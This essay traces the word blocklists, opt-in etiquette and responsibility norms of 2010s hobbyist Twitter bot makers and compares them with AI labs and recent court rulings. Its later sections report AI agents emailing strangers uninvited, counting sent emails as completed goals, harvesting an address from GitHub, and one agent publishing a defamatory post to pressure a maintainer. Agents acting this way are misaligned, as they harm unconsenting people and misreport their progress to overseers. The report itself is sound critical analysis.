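# Content Norms and Word Blocklists of 2010s Bot Makers, and Their Fate in AI Labs

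## The bot makers of the 2010s and how their bots produced text

A bot is a program that publishes text without a person writing or approving each message. In the 2010s, a loose community of artists, poets and programmers ran bots as a hobby or an art form. Their bots, mostly on Twitter, posted generated jokes, verse and mash-ups of other people's writing. The Daily Dot distinguished these bot makers from the spammers who used the same tools, and attributed their work largely to curiosity about language and computation.

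A program that posts jokes around the clock can also post slurs, so the bot makers wrote rules to prevent it. AI labs, the companies that develop and deploy large AI models, now have rules and filters that look similar. A lab may have taken a rule from the hobbyists or arrived at it independently, and other hobbyist rules may have disappeared when the hobby did.

### People and meetings

Darius Kazemi, whom the newsletter Exolymph introduced as the community's best-known member, had worked for years as a video game programmer. Kazemi made a first Twitter bot in May 2012. In a round table that Autostraddle published in April 2016, Kazemi named as influences a book by Ian Bogost on building things instead of writing essays and the computer-generated poetry of Allison Parrish. Parrish, a programmer, poet and teacher, had started @everyword in 2007, an account that posted every word in English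 over seven years and drew more than 100,000 followers. The round table also included thricedotted, a graduate student in natural language processing who had built @portmanteau_bot without knowing that a community of bot makers existed.

Rob Dubbin, a writer for the satirical American television show *The Colbert Report*, made Olivia Taters, a bot that imitated a teenager. In October 2013 Dubbin and the software developer Leonard Richardson built @RealHumanPraise for the show. The bot turned film reviews into fake praise for Fox News and posted every two minutes. Richardson reported on the personal site Crummy (2013) that it had about 11,000 followers the day after the show's taping, while Richardson's next most popular bot had 145.

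Parker Higgins planned to build a bot from digitised sheet music but dropped the idea when much of the music turned out to be racist, a story he retold in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* (2016). Martin O'Leary, who publishes as mewo2, wrote the fullest set of guidelines, *Ethical bot-making*.

Most of these bots were small. In March 2014, Kazemi told The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a Washington radio programme, that a typical bot took a few hours to write because free web services supplied the synonyms and rhymes. One person usually chose the material, wrote the code and watched the results, so it was usually clear who was responsible for what a bot produced.

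Kazemi organised the first Bot Summit on 23 November 2013. Flores's *Bot Summit* describes a four-hour gathering in Boston, with participants from around the world joining online. According to the programme in Kidscodecs' *Bot Makers*, Parrish spoke on @everyword, Tully Hansen on a taxonomy of bots, and Dubbin and Richardson on their political bots. Kazemi also led a session on the ethics of bot-making. Richardson was dissatisfied with part of that discussion because people kept conflating what is ethical with what Twitter's terms of service allow. More summits followed in 2014 and 2016, the last at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, according to Varia's *Introduction* (2020).

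Between summits the community talked online. Hon came across the hashtag #botALLY in June 2014 (*Episode One Hundred and Seven*, 2014). A group on the chat service Slack took the same name, and O'Leary credited its members with most of the ideas in the guidelines. Botwiki, a website about creative bots, ran a separate Slack community called Botmakers at Botmakers.org.

Botmakers had a code of conduct, which the project's own description, Botwiki's *Botmakers*, required every member to read and follow. In the spring of 2016 Larson reported, in *Why Microsoft believes that AI bots are the only logical path forward*, that the code applied to all the bots created by the group's more than 700 members. This was unusual for a chat group, whose rules normally cover only how members treat one another. The code was probably hard to enforce, since the organiser, Stefan Bohacek, had no control over members'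 Twitter accounts and could presumably do little more than expel someone.

George Buckenham ran Cheap Bots Done Quick, a free service that hosted other people's bots, and warned users that any bot that posted slurs or insults, or contacted people without their consent, would be removed. In *An Introduction to Twitter Bots with Tracery*, Graham (2017) passed the warning on to historians learning to make bots.

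The community shrank after 2016, when public discussion shifted from what Kazemi, on Tiny Subversions, called "bot fever" to a "bot scare". It shrank again in 2023, when Twitter began charging for the access that bots need. Botmakers survives as a web forum. Its current guidelines cover civility among members and, for environmental reasons, forbid promoting generative AI.

### Five ways to generate a post

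The simplest method is to fill a template. Graham's teaching example is a potted plant with a Twitter account. The maker writes a sentence with gaps, "I [being] [place]", then lists four phrases for the plant's state ("am so lonely", "am begging you") and three for its position ("in a pot", "on the windowsill"). The program picks one phrase from each list and posts the result, such as "I am so lonely on the windowsill". There are only twelve possible posts, so the maker can read them all in advance. *What is a Twitter bot?* (White, 2015) gives the pattern for Kazemi's Metaphor-a-Minute as "a [noun] is a [noun]: [adjective] and [adjective]". With a thousand words available for each gap, such a pattern would have a trillion possible outputs, too many for the maker to read.

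Kazemi's Two Headlines took a headline from the front page of Google News and replaced its subject with the subject of another headline. White's examples include "Google to buy Syria in $3.2 billion deal". The results read well because professional journalists wrote both halves, which is also why Kazemi at first saw little need to filter them.

Parrish's @everyword posted the words of a dictionary one at a time, without combining them. Kazemi used it to illustrate the writer and bot maker Mark Sample's distinction between closed bots, which have a fixed stock of things they can post, and open bots, which take in new material from the world. A maker can, at least in principle, inspect everything a closed bot could post. Two Headlines was open, so nobody could know days in advance what it would post.

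A Markov chain program generates text by counting which words follow each word in a source text. It starts with one word, picks the next at random in proportion to those counts, and repeats. Suppose the whole source is "The nurse fed the baby. The farmer shot the fox." Four different words follow "the", once each, so each has a one-in-four chance of coming next. Every other word has only one possible successor or ends the sentence. Starting from "the", the program will therefore write "The farmer shot the baby" one time in sixteen (¼ × ¼), though the source contains neither that sentence nor any offensive words. The bot Olivia Taters used a related method with larger pieces, joining phrases from other people's tweets.

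Other bots replied to people. Muffinlabs' *The Current State of Bots on Twitter* (2012) described the classic way to make a joke bot, which was to search the public stream for a keyword and reply to whoever used it. Less intrusive bots replied only to messages addressed to them. Graham's @tinyarchae, a bot about a dysfunctional archaeological dig, looked for words such as "should" or "maybe" in those messages and could answer, "This isn't magic 8 ball, you know." Two such bots can keep replying to each other indefinitely, so Buckenham's service gave every exchange a 5 per cent chance of getting no reply, which ended these conversations after about twenty exchanges on average.

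### Filters and their errors

Bot makers usually protected against bad output with an output filter, which checks generated text before anyone sees it. The filter was usually a blocklist, a list of words that cause the program to reject any text containing them. Kazemi (2013), in *New npm package for bot-makers*, released one called wordfilter. It uses a substring match, so it rejects a text if a listed string occurs anywhere in it, even inside another word. It rejects "homogenous", for example, because the first four letters are also a slur. This is a false positive, a harmless text that the filter blocks. The filter would also let through "The farmer shot the baby", because none of its words is offensive on its own. This would be a false negative, a harmful text that the filter misses.

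Both errors need counting, because a filter can do well on one and badly on the other. If a bot drafts 1,000 posts, 10 of them harmful, and the filter blocks 50, including 8 of the harmful ones, the filter has made 42 false positives (about 4 per cent of the harmless posts) and 2 false negatives (a fifth of the harmful ones). A longer blocklist usually produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Kazemi openly accepted that trade-off. False positives do little harm in a joke bot, since the program can discard a draft and make another, and no reader is waiting for an answer.

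### How a language model differs

A language model, the kind of system behind present-day chatbots, produces text with the same loop as the word chain. It estimates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A simple chain gets the probabilities by looking up the last word in a table of counts, whereas a language model passes everything written so far, often many thousands of words, through a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Training first tunes these numbers to predict text from an enormous corpus, and further training on examples and ratings of good answers pushes them towards the behaviour the lab wants. A bot maker could delete a disliked word from the table, but a lab that forbids a word in the output does not remove what the network has learned about its meaning, which is spread across the numbers. As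 thricedotted pointed out in 2016, people cannot easily read what such a network has learned.

A lab can therefore place a safeguard at three points. It can filter the training data, removing documents before the model learns from them. It can train the model to refuse or to answer differently. And it can check the finished text, either against a blocklist or with a classifier, a trained model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. Makers of template bots and word chains could vet the source material and check the output, but they could not train the bots to refuse or to answer differently. The fixes that people proposed for Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages in March 2016, had the same gap. MIT Technology Review's *How to fix Microsoft's offensive chatbot using tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) listed a set of banned terms, limits on what the program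 could learn from users, and a human moderator, then objected that none of them addressed the real problem, that Tay "had no idea what it was saying".

### Two forerunners

Miranda Mowbray, a researcher at HP Laboratories in Bristol, worked through many of the same problems in *Ethics for Bots* (2002), a decade before Kazemi's first bot. The lab reissued a revised version in 2005. The paper's cases come mainly from MOOs, shared, text-only online worlds where people and bots met as characters and could be hard to tell apart. In one MOO, Little Italy, friends told a user that a bot, Gnagna, was a girl who fancied him. He decided that her odd replies must be in code and asked Mowbray how to decipher them.

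Mowbray listed six problems with bots: people mistake them for humans, they collect private information, they flood conversations with messages, they give their owners an unfair advantage, their behaviour can puzzle even their programmers, and a community's staff can misuse them. Little Italy was an example of unfair advantage. Users there earned the local currency by working in a virtual factory, until some of them built bots that worked 24 hours a day. The money supply and prices rose sharply, and the inhabitants went back to barter.

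Mowbray thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to design an interesting bot that always behaves well, so most of the proposed remedies concern what happens after something goes wrong. Mowbray proposed that a bot should give signs that it is not human, and that users should be able to reach its programmer or another responsible person through the bot itself. It should also be possible to switch off particular actions in an emergency. At a reviewer's prompting, Mowbray added that community staff should be able to disable a bot's actions but not reprogram it freely, because staff might misuse a bot too.

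The bot makers of the 2010s reached several of the same conclusions, probably without having read the paper. Neither Kazemi's early posts nor Richardson's essay mentions it, but that is weak evidence, because blog posts seldom cite conference papers.

The other forerunner was SmarterChild, a commercial chatbot that ActiveBuddy launched about ten years before Apple's Siri. It answered questions about sport, weather and share prices on AOL's instant-messaging service. Robert Hoffer, a co-founder, told Larson that the program's number one "knowledge domain" was its curse-word filter. Traffic rose at about three in the afternoon, and users tried hardest to talk the bot into sex. At least one company was therefore filtering bad language long before wordfilter existed, which counts against any claim that the industry learned the idea from artists on Twitter. Microsoft bought the firm in 2007, nine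 years before it released Tay, and shut the technology down.

### The norms in writing

Apart from the Botmakers code, the community's rules appeared piecemeal, mostly as blog posts. Kazemi wrote three of the six main texts, and O'Leary's guidelines draw on Kazemi and Richardson, so the written record comes from a few people. The best sign that the norms were held more widely is O'Leary's remark that they were already common among bot makers.

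- 16 March 2013: Kazemi (2013), in *Basic Twitter bot etiquette*, told makers to contact only people who had opted in, to leave existing hashtags alone and to stay within Twitter's limits on traffic.
- 12 September 2013: Kazemi released wordfilter for other programmers to build into their own bots.
- November 2013: Richardson's essay "Bots Should Punch Up", on Crummy, borrowed from comedy the rule that a joke's target should have more social standing than its teller.
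- 23 June 2015: Kazemi (2015), in *Transphobic joke detection*, took on a kind of joke in Two Headlines that demeaned transgender people.
- February 2016: participants in a workshop at a New York research institute published a "botifesto", Data & Society's *How to think about bots*, which asked makers to examine and state the values behind their bots.
- Undated, but later than the joke filter, which they mention: O'Leary's guidelines gathered most of these rules under the principle "First, do no harm" and placed the final responsibility for a bot on its creator.

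## The maker's responsibility for what a bot says

Bot makers held that they were responsible for everything their bots published, including posts they did not foresee and would never have approved. They were expected to take complaints, fix the problem and not blame the program. A maker could be responsible for a post without having meant it.

In *The strange journey of Metaphor-a-Minute*, Kazemi (2012) described learning this within days of the bot's launch, when it posted a metaphor built around a homophobic slur. Kazemi had wrongly assumed that Wordnik, the online dictionary that supplied the random words, filtered out such terms. A reader asked in the comments whether a program without intentions can produce a slur at all, any more than Scrabble tiles thrown on the floor can. Kazemi replied that a slur without intent is still a slur, and that having said something racist is different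 from being racist. Because the bot posted in public, Kazemi had to answer to the public, and admitted that this was partly self-protection.

### Three formulations

In the 2013 post that announced wordfilter, Kazemi gave a test for bots, which is that a bot should say nothing its maker would not say. A maker can apply this test to a list of words in an afternoon, but the result depends on what that maker is willing to say. Kazemi left ordinary swear words off the list because he had no objection to them. A maker who habitually used slurs could pass the same test with a much nastier bot.

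Richardson told other makers that a bot "is an extension of your will", and O'Leary used nearly the same words as a heading. This is the strictest view of the maker's responsibility, because it treats the bot as a tool, like a megaphone, so only the maker can be blamed for what it says.

Higgins, loosely paraphrasing Kazemi, compared a bot to a child. People should not read the bot as Higgins, but Higgins is responsible for it and does not want to see it misbehave. On this view, the maker's failing is poor supervision, which fits unforeseen output better than the megaphone comparison does, since Kazemi had not intended the slur in any ordinary sense. But the child comparison fails too, because a bot of the 2010s would never grow up and take over responsibility for itself. It would go on making the same mistake until somebody changed the code.

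### The argument, premise by premise

O'Leary's guidelines contain the makings of an argument for the norm:

1. A bot only carries out instructions that its maker gave it.
2. The maker can foresee the kinds of accident and abuse that will occur, even if not the particular post.
3. The maker can decline to release the bot.
4. So the maker is responsible for what the bot publishes.

The claim that a bot only carries out instructions is plainly true of Graham's potted plant, since the maker typed in every phrase. It is less true of Metaphor-a-Minute, whose slur came from someone else's dictionary, and even less true of a bot that repeats what strangers send it. In Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who ran a bot that made paintings, said that people could get most reply bots to post inflammatory things without the owner being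 able to control it. Another researcher, Nicholas Diakopoulos, pointed out in the same article that people are involved in almost every step of building such a system. Both can be right, and the case for holding makers responsible depends only on Diakopoulos's point. No one writes instructions telling a language model to produce a given sentence, but people still chose the training data, the tests and the release date, and no court can make the model itself pay damages.

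Foreseeability alone is perhaps too easy a test to meet, because any program with a large enough vocabulary can produce a threat or a libel. It would make the maker of a harmless dictionary bot as responsible as the maker of a trolling tool. Likelihood has to count too, and it grows with the number of posts. A bot that posts every two minutes, as @RealHumanPraise did, publishes 262,800 posts a year. If one post in 100,000 were vile, the bot would publish between two and three vile posts a year on average, and would have only about a 7 per cent chance of publishing none (0.99999 multiplied by itself 262,800 times). On deliberate abuse, O'Leary thought that everyone knows the internet has trolls. The troll is to blame, but so is a maker who built the bot without considering trolls.

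The maker's responsibility rests mostly on the freedom not to release a bot. When people objected that no one can prevent all harm, O'Leary answered that sometimes, then, we should not make the thing we want to make: "A bot which does not exist harms no-one." Such a bot also helps no one, and elsewhere O'Leary asked makers to weigh a bot's benefits against the harm. O'Leary did not mean the slogan literally. If Mowbray was right that an interesting bot which always behaves well may be impossible, a literal reading would rule out every interesting bot. Weighing benefits against harm is usually easy for a joke bot, because little is lost if it isn't released, but harder for a bot that reports earthquakes.

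Woolley, boyd and colleagues (2016) objected in *Botifesto* that bots are semi-autonomous, with behaviour that depends partly on what the programmer intended and partly on how algorithms respond to a great many inputs. They wrote that blaming the human behind a bot can therefore be "sorely misplaced", especially since some makers build bots precisely to do things the makers did not anticipate. This is a good objection to the phrase "extension of your will", because it is hard to will something you did not anticipate. It is a much weaker objection to the argument from release, because someone who builds a machine to be surprising has chosen to give up control of what it says and then publishes it anyway. Woolley and colleagues partly conceded this, holding that responsibility becomes complicated without disappearing and that room for messiness does not excuse releasing things indiscriminately.

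A sharper disagreement concerns blame. *Is That Social Bot Behaving Unethically?*, an opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, makes culpability depend on what the developers knew. It holds developers culpable for what their bot does if they ignored good practice. If they followed it, they deserve "pity and pardon", but should still apologise, correct the fault at once and tell other developers what happened. O'Leary would have asked for much the same response. The four-step argument supports these duties better than it supports blame, because the person who could have held the bot back can usually also fix it. Whether releasing it was wrong depends on the odds of harm and the benefits. But developers largely write their own good practice, so the column's standard could let a careless industry excuse itself.

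### The ventriloquist's licence

At the first Bot Summit, Richardson compared a bot's author to a ventriloquist. Audiences accept lines from a ventriloquist's dummy that they would not accept from the performer directly. Richardson's example was Tom Servo, a robot puppet in the television comedy *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, whose lines would be creepy if the puppeteer, Kevin Murphy, delivered them without the puppet. Comedians and artists have similar freedom.

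This is hard to reconcile with Kazemi's test. The joke of @RealHumanPraise was that its makers did not mean the praise, so a literal reading of the test would forbid the bot. The test makes more sense as a rule about what a maker would not say even in character. Kazemi also used it this way, since wordfilter blocks slurs but not opinions.

For Richardson, the licence ends when the joke mocks someone of lower standing than the teller. After that, blaming the dummy, a stage persona or a bot is no defence. The audience matters too. Comedians tell one another jokes they would never tell on stage, and Kazemi thought the slur might have been a different matter if only philosophers and bot builders could read Metaphor-a-Minute. That exception seldom helps on a public platform, where, as O'Leary noted, anyone can show a screenshot to people who have never heard of the bot.

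Comparing a bot to a ventriloquist's dummy explains why its maker can't use the persona as an excuse, but not why the maker is also responsible for lines they didn't know the bot would say. A ventriloquist knows every line before the dummy delivers it, while the maker of a word-chain bot may first read a line when everyone else does.

### A drug purchase and a death threat

In early 2015 two bots attracted the attention of the authorities for things that no one had specifically told them to do.

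The Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, made the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that had $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on a random item from Agora, an online black market. The sellers posted the items to an art gallery in St. Gallen. According to *Random Darknet Shopper*, an exhibition text from the Swiss university EPFL, the bot bought 12 items between October 2014 and January 2015, and the sixth was a pack of ten ecstasy pills. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) lists other purchases, including counterfeit jeans, a scan of a bogus Hungarian passport and a set of fire brigade master keys. The public prosecutor seized the work on 12 January, the day after the exhibition closed.

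The artists had already told *The Guardian* that they were responsible for everything the bot did, because they had executed the code. This would have been hard to deny, since anyone who sends a random shopper to a black market should expect it to buy drugs. They still prepared a defence. Weisskopf told Vice that the two had never possessed the pills, because possession usually means that the police find drugs in somebody's pockets. The prosecutor dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the work raised outweighed the small risk of displaying the drugs. That decision excused the artists' conduct without shifting responsibility to the bot, but it was made by one prosecutor about one artwork, and no court tested it.

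The Amsterdam case is harder because the bot had two makers. Jeffry van der Goot, a software developer, ran the bot, using software written by a student in France known as Wxcafe. It cut up and recombined Van der Goot's old tweets. In February 2015, the bot replied to another bot with "I seriously want to kill people" in connection with an upcoming event in Amsterdam. The police visited Van der Goot, who explained what a Twitter bot was and deleted the bot at their request.

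Van der Goot told *The Guardian*, as quoted in Sophos' *Robot tweets "I seriously want to kill people", prompts police response*, that a random generator could of course produce something bad, but that it did not feel right to treat its output as something Van der Goot had said. Van der Goot thus conceded that this kind of accident was foreseeable. The objection to being treated as the speaker is also reasonable, since Van der Goot had threatened nobody. The hobbyist norm is compatible with both points if it holds makers responsible for a bot's posts without treating them as having written those posts.

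It is less helpful on who the maker was. Wxcafe wrote the algorithm, while Van der Goot supplied the words and the account and decided to keep the bot running. Sophos's writer guessed that legal responsibility would fall on whoever programmed a bot, but the police questioned the person whose name was on the account. Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* adds that Wxcafe apologised to Van der Goot, so both acted to some extent as if they were responsible. By O'Leary's reasoning, Van der Goot, who could see the posts and switch the bot off, probably bears the larger share of the responsibility.

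### Warnings, policies and courts

The Amsterdam arrangement is now the usual one. A lab trains a model, another company offers it to customers, and a user types the question. Labs generally warn that answers may be wrong, and publish usage policies that restrict what users may do and give duties to businesses that build on their models. Courts have given different answers on whether any of this moves responsibility away from the lab or the business.

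A business is unlikely to escape responsibility for what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website promised Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, a discount that the airline later refused to give. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that Moffatt won $650.88 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This standard is milder than O'Leary's, since a company that had taken reasonable care might not have been liable. The case also carries little weight as precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow lawyers, described it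 as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

Warnings helped protect OpenAI from a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had been involved in embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, as Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, summarises them: given the warnings, a reasonable user would not have taken the answer as fact; the same warnings ruled out the required degree of fault; and Walters had suffered no measurable harm. Riehl had recognised the story as false within 90 minutes and never published it. These facts strongly favoured OpenAI, so the ruling is of little help in predicting how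 a court would treat a falsehood that readers believe and spread. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation claim over statements by Google's Bard chatbot, without deciding the claim itself (Claims Journal, 2026).

German courts have been less receptive to such defences. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement about the campaign group Campact through the account @grok. The statement was that taxpayers funded the group, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. This case is the closest to the hobbyists' situation, since @grok is a bot that posts on X, the platform they knew as Twitter.

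The fullest reasoning is in LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court's judgment on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. When someone searched for a publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", the overview answered "Yes" and described dishonest practices, apparently mixing in facts about other firms. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those firms. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and that users know they should check it. The court held that the statements were Google's own, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms. It reasoned that users' ability to check the claims did not excuse Google for making them, and that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also noted that without this rule the publisher might have no one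 to sue, since no other website had made the false statements.

This is close to the bot makers' position, including on fault. The publisher sought an order that Google stop making the claims, which, unlike an award of damages, does not require proof of fault. The case also shows the value of O'Leary's advice to make it obvious how to reach a bot's maker. When the publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint, Google replied that it could not process it at that address and sent them to an online form. Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in a parallel case.

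The core of the norm survives, since an organisation often cannot blame its program, but the courts did not get this from bot makers. The Munich judges reasoned from cases about search engines and newspaper front pages, and the Canadian tribunal reasoned from ordinary negligence. Voluntary acceptance of responsibility has survived less well. Kazemi and the Darknet artists accepted responsibility without a court ordering them to, while Air Canada, OpenAI and Google all contested it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hobbyist who accepted responsibility generally only had to apologise, while a company could lose a great deal of money.

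O'Leary's willingness to go without a bot has defenders outside the labs. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, even if that makes AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. They estimate that AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes an overview on every Google search, but even a hundredth of it would be nearly 14 million a day. Most of these errors would be harmless, but a hobbyist whose bot made that many would have taken it down.

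## Asking before contact and not passing as a person

Accepting responsibility only helps after a bot has bothered someone. Bot makers also had rules about whom a bot could approach in the first place. Kazemi set out four in the etiquette post of March 2013, partly to keep bots from being obnoxious and partly to reduce the chance that Twitter would ban them:

- Don't mention people who haven't opted in. On Twitter, a post containing "@" and a username notifies that user, so a mention interrupts somebody.
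- Don't follow people who haven't opted in. Spam bots followed everyone who used a word such as "iPad", and Twitter disliked it.
- Don't use an existing hashtag, a label that gathers many people's posts on one subject. Bots selling pharmaceuticals attached popular hashtags to their advertisements, which Twitter called "hashtag pollution".
- Don't exceed the rate limits, Twitter's caps on how often a program may use its service. A program can avoid this by counting its own requests.

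The first three rules protect other people's attention. *The bot scare* (Kazemi, 2019), an essay written in 2018, defines a bot as a computer that tries to talk to humans through technology designed for humans to talk to each other. People look at a mention because it usually comes from a person, and a bot takes advantage of that habit. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes a Motherboard article in which Dubbin called Twitter a commons and objected to makers who "spray" their art on the people there.

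Kazemi also explained how to automate consent:

1. A user posts "@examplebot mention me".
2. The program recognises the phrase and adds the username to a stored list.
3. Whenever the bot mentions somebody, it takes the name from that list.
4. Now and then the bot posts an invitation that explains the phrase. The invitation mentions nobody, so it doesn't break the rule.

A bot could follow back anyone who followed it. The list is an allowlist of people, and if the program misses a request, the only harm is that someone doesn't get a mention they wanted. Kazemi didn't describe a phrase for leaving the list, so a careful maker would have had to add one.

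### Followers and strangers

Dubbin used a looser test for Olivia Taters, which replied only to its followers. The journalist Sarah Jeong, quoted by Boing Boing, described them as people who had consented to a robot tweeting at them. That is a generous reading, because some people follow an account only to read it. Some may also not have known it was a robot. IBTimes' *Twitter Suspends Beloved Teenage Bot 'Olivia'* reports that it became known as the bot people were most likely to mistake for a human. Followers who took it for a real teenager had not consented to hear from a robot.

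Robot J. McCarthy (@RedScareBot) searched Twitter for words such as "communism" and "socialism" and, without asking first, replied to whoever had used them with a put-down in the style of a 1950s American anti-communist. Kazemi's post named it as an example of what not to do. By the time O'Leary (mewo2) wrote about it, the bot had posted two and a half million tweets, which is more than 680 a day even if spread over ten years. O'Leary had yet to find anyone who didn't think it was annoying.

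O'Leary used the case to explain why scale matters. A person who makes an off-colour joke can notice the reaction, apologise and stop, while a bot can repeat the joke hundreds of times a day for years, turning a slip into a campaign of harassment. Because the bot found people by keyword search, anyone who often discussed socialism would have received the joke often, even if most recipients saw it only once or twice.

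Even well-meant bots can bother people who didn't ask to hear from them. An essay in the New York Review of Books (2015) describes a "Love Bot" that sent sympathy to anyone who used the word "depressed". The essayist had used it lightly and was annoyed to get sympathy from a program. Another bot, @ComposedOf, corrected everyone who wrote "comprised of". @CancelThatCard, which warned people who had posted pictures of their bank cards, also broke the opt-in rule, though the people it warned had more reason to be grateful.

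### Bots that look like machines

Kazemi avoided most of these difficulties by making bots that rarely interacted with people directly. He also took care to make them seem "inhuman and alien" because, as he says in the passage Rosenberg quotes, something really bad hurts less coming from a very simple, obviously artificial bot than from a humanoid robot.

This is plausible, but Kazemi offered no evidence for it. Parrish made a related point about Tay, Microsoft's bot, which had the persona of a teenage girl and posted far faster than anyone could check. Parrish told Autostraddle that the problem was less the bad words than the setting, because the meaning of language depends partly on who is speaking and where. By that reasoning, the same insult can be worse when it comes from a bot with a human persona.

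Cases of people mistaking bots for humans only partly support Kazemi's claim. Vice's *The User Experience Researcher Who Was Fooled by a Twitter Bot* interviews a researcher who believed for about a month that Olivia Taters was a person. She laughed at herself when she found out, and became keen on bots. But she had seen only a handful of its funnier tweets, and the bot had never insulted or even answered her, so her good humour is weak evidence for or against the claim. Another bot, @ElizaRBarr, answered supporters of GamerGate, an online harassment campaign, with a psychotherapist's stock questions. A man who argued with it wrote that a bot had swindled him: "The shame." His embarrassment came from the disguise, since the bot's words were polite.

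Human personas also make fraud easier. Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* describes accounts that claimed to live in the recipient's city, struck up a rapport and steered people towards paid pages. They stayed in character when people tried to expose them, but one replied "Pineapple" when a tester told it to in a numerical computer code that few people would have read. The scheme would have failed if the accounts had been designed to look nonhuman, which is perhaps a better argument for the norm than the one about insults.

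### Thank-you notes nobody wanted

In December 2025 a group of AI agents, language models that can operate a computer by themselves, did by email roughly what the Love Bot had done on Twitter. They were part of AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage that gives models from several companies their own computers and email accounts, and sets them a common goal. For Christmas week the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the instructions, under which an act would count only once its recipient had confirmed appreciating it. The agents mostly counted sent emails instead. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply, from someone in the chair-caning business. These figures come from a summary that a model wrote, which may contain mistakes.

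One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how the agent got his address. It added ".patch" to the GitHub URL of one of Pike's code contributions, which displays the contributor's email. The message thanked Pike for four decades of work, named the model as the sender and included a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry.

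So the email disclosed its origin, but this did not placate Pike. Rich Hickey, the creator of Clojure, got a similar one and mocked it for expressing "an emotion unfelt" (Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*). Kazemi may be right that an insult hurts somewhat less when it obviously comes from a machine, but a compliment seems to lose its value too, leaving the recipient with only an interruption.

Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, answered his email with one word, "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. On 26 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and soon afterwards he barred them from proposing code or commenting on GitHub. Binksmith admitted to Willison that the change should have come sooner. Over two weeks in the autumn, the agents had sent about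 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most contained errors. Willison objected to the project because it let software take up strangers' time without human review, whether or not the emails contained errors.

The project later loosened the ban. According to AI Village's FAQ, an agent must now submit a proposed message and its recipient to staff, who approve it if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote first. That exception is close to Olivia Taters's reply rule, but AI Village probably arrived at it independently, since Binksmith attributed the December change to the angry reception. The approval step is weaker than opt-in because staff guess what recipients would want instead of asking them.

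Enforcement has become harder too. Kazemi's bot could mention only people on a list, while an AI agent with a web browser can reach people in many ways. Willison first thought the project should have disabled the agents' email accounts, then realised that they could register for free ones elsewhere. Some of the restraint therefore has to come from instructions, which a model might not follow.

### An attack on a volunteer

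In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent was responding to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers, so the first contact was arguably invited. But the project accepted contributions only from people, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

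Kazemi's four rules would hardly have covered this, because they restrict whom a bot may address, and a blog post about somebody needn't be addressed to them. This agent did, however, post the link in the discussion of the rejected code. The case also counts against a broad version of the claim that machines hurt less. Willison thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated, but Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent. Damage to a reputation depends on what readers believe, so knowing that a program wrote the accusation doesn't help the victim much.

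The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. In a personality file, the operator told the agent "You're not a chatbot", urged it to have strong opinions and never back down, and gave as its only real rule "Don't be an asshole." Kazemi had introduced the 2013 etiquette with almost the same words as that rule, but then turned them into four instructions that a programmer could check, whereas the operator left the model to interpret the rule.

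The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. The operator then apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, and Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the machine the agent ran on. Deletion was also the hobbyists' usual remedy, but an attentive hobbyist would have deleted the agent on the first day.

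### The user's consent and the recipient's

With "mention me", the person who gave permission was also the one the bot would contact. An AI assistant usually has both a user who sets it to work and a separate recipient who may never have heard of it.

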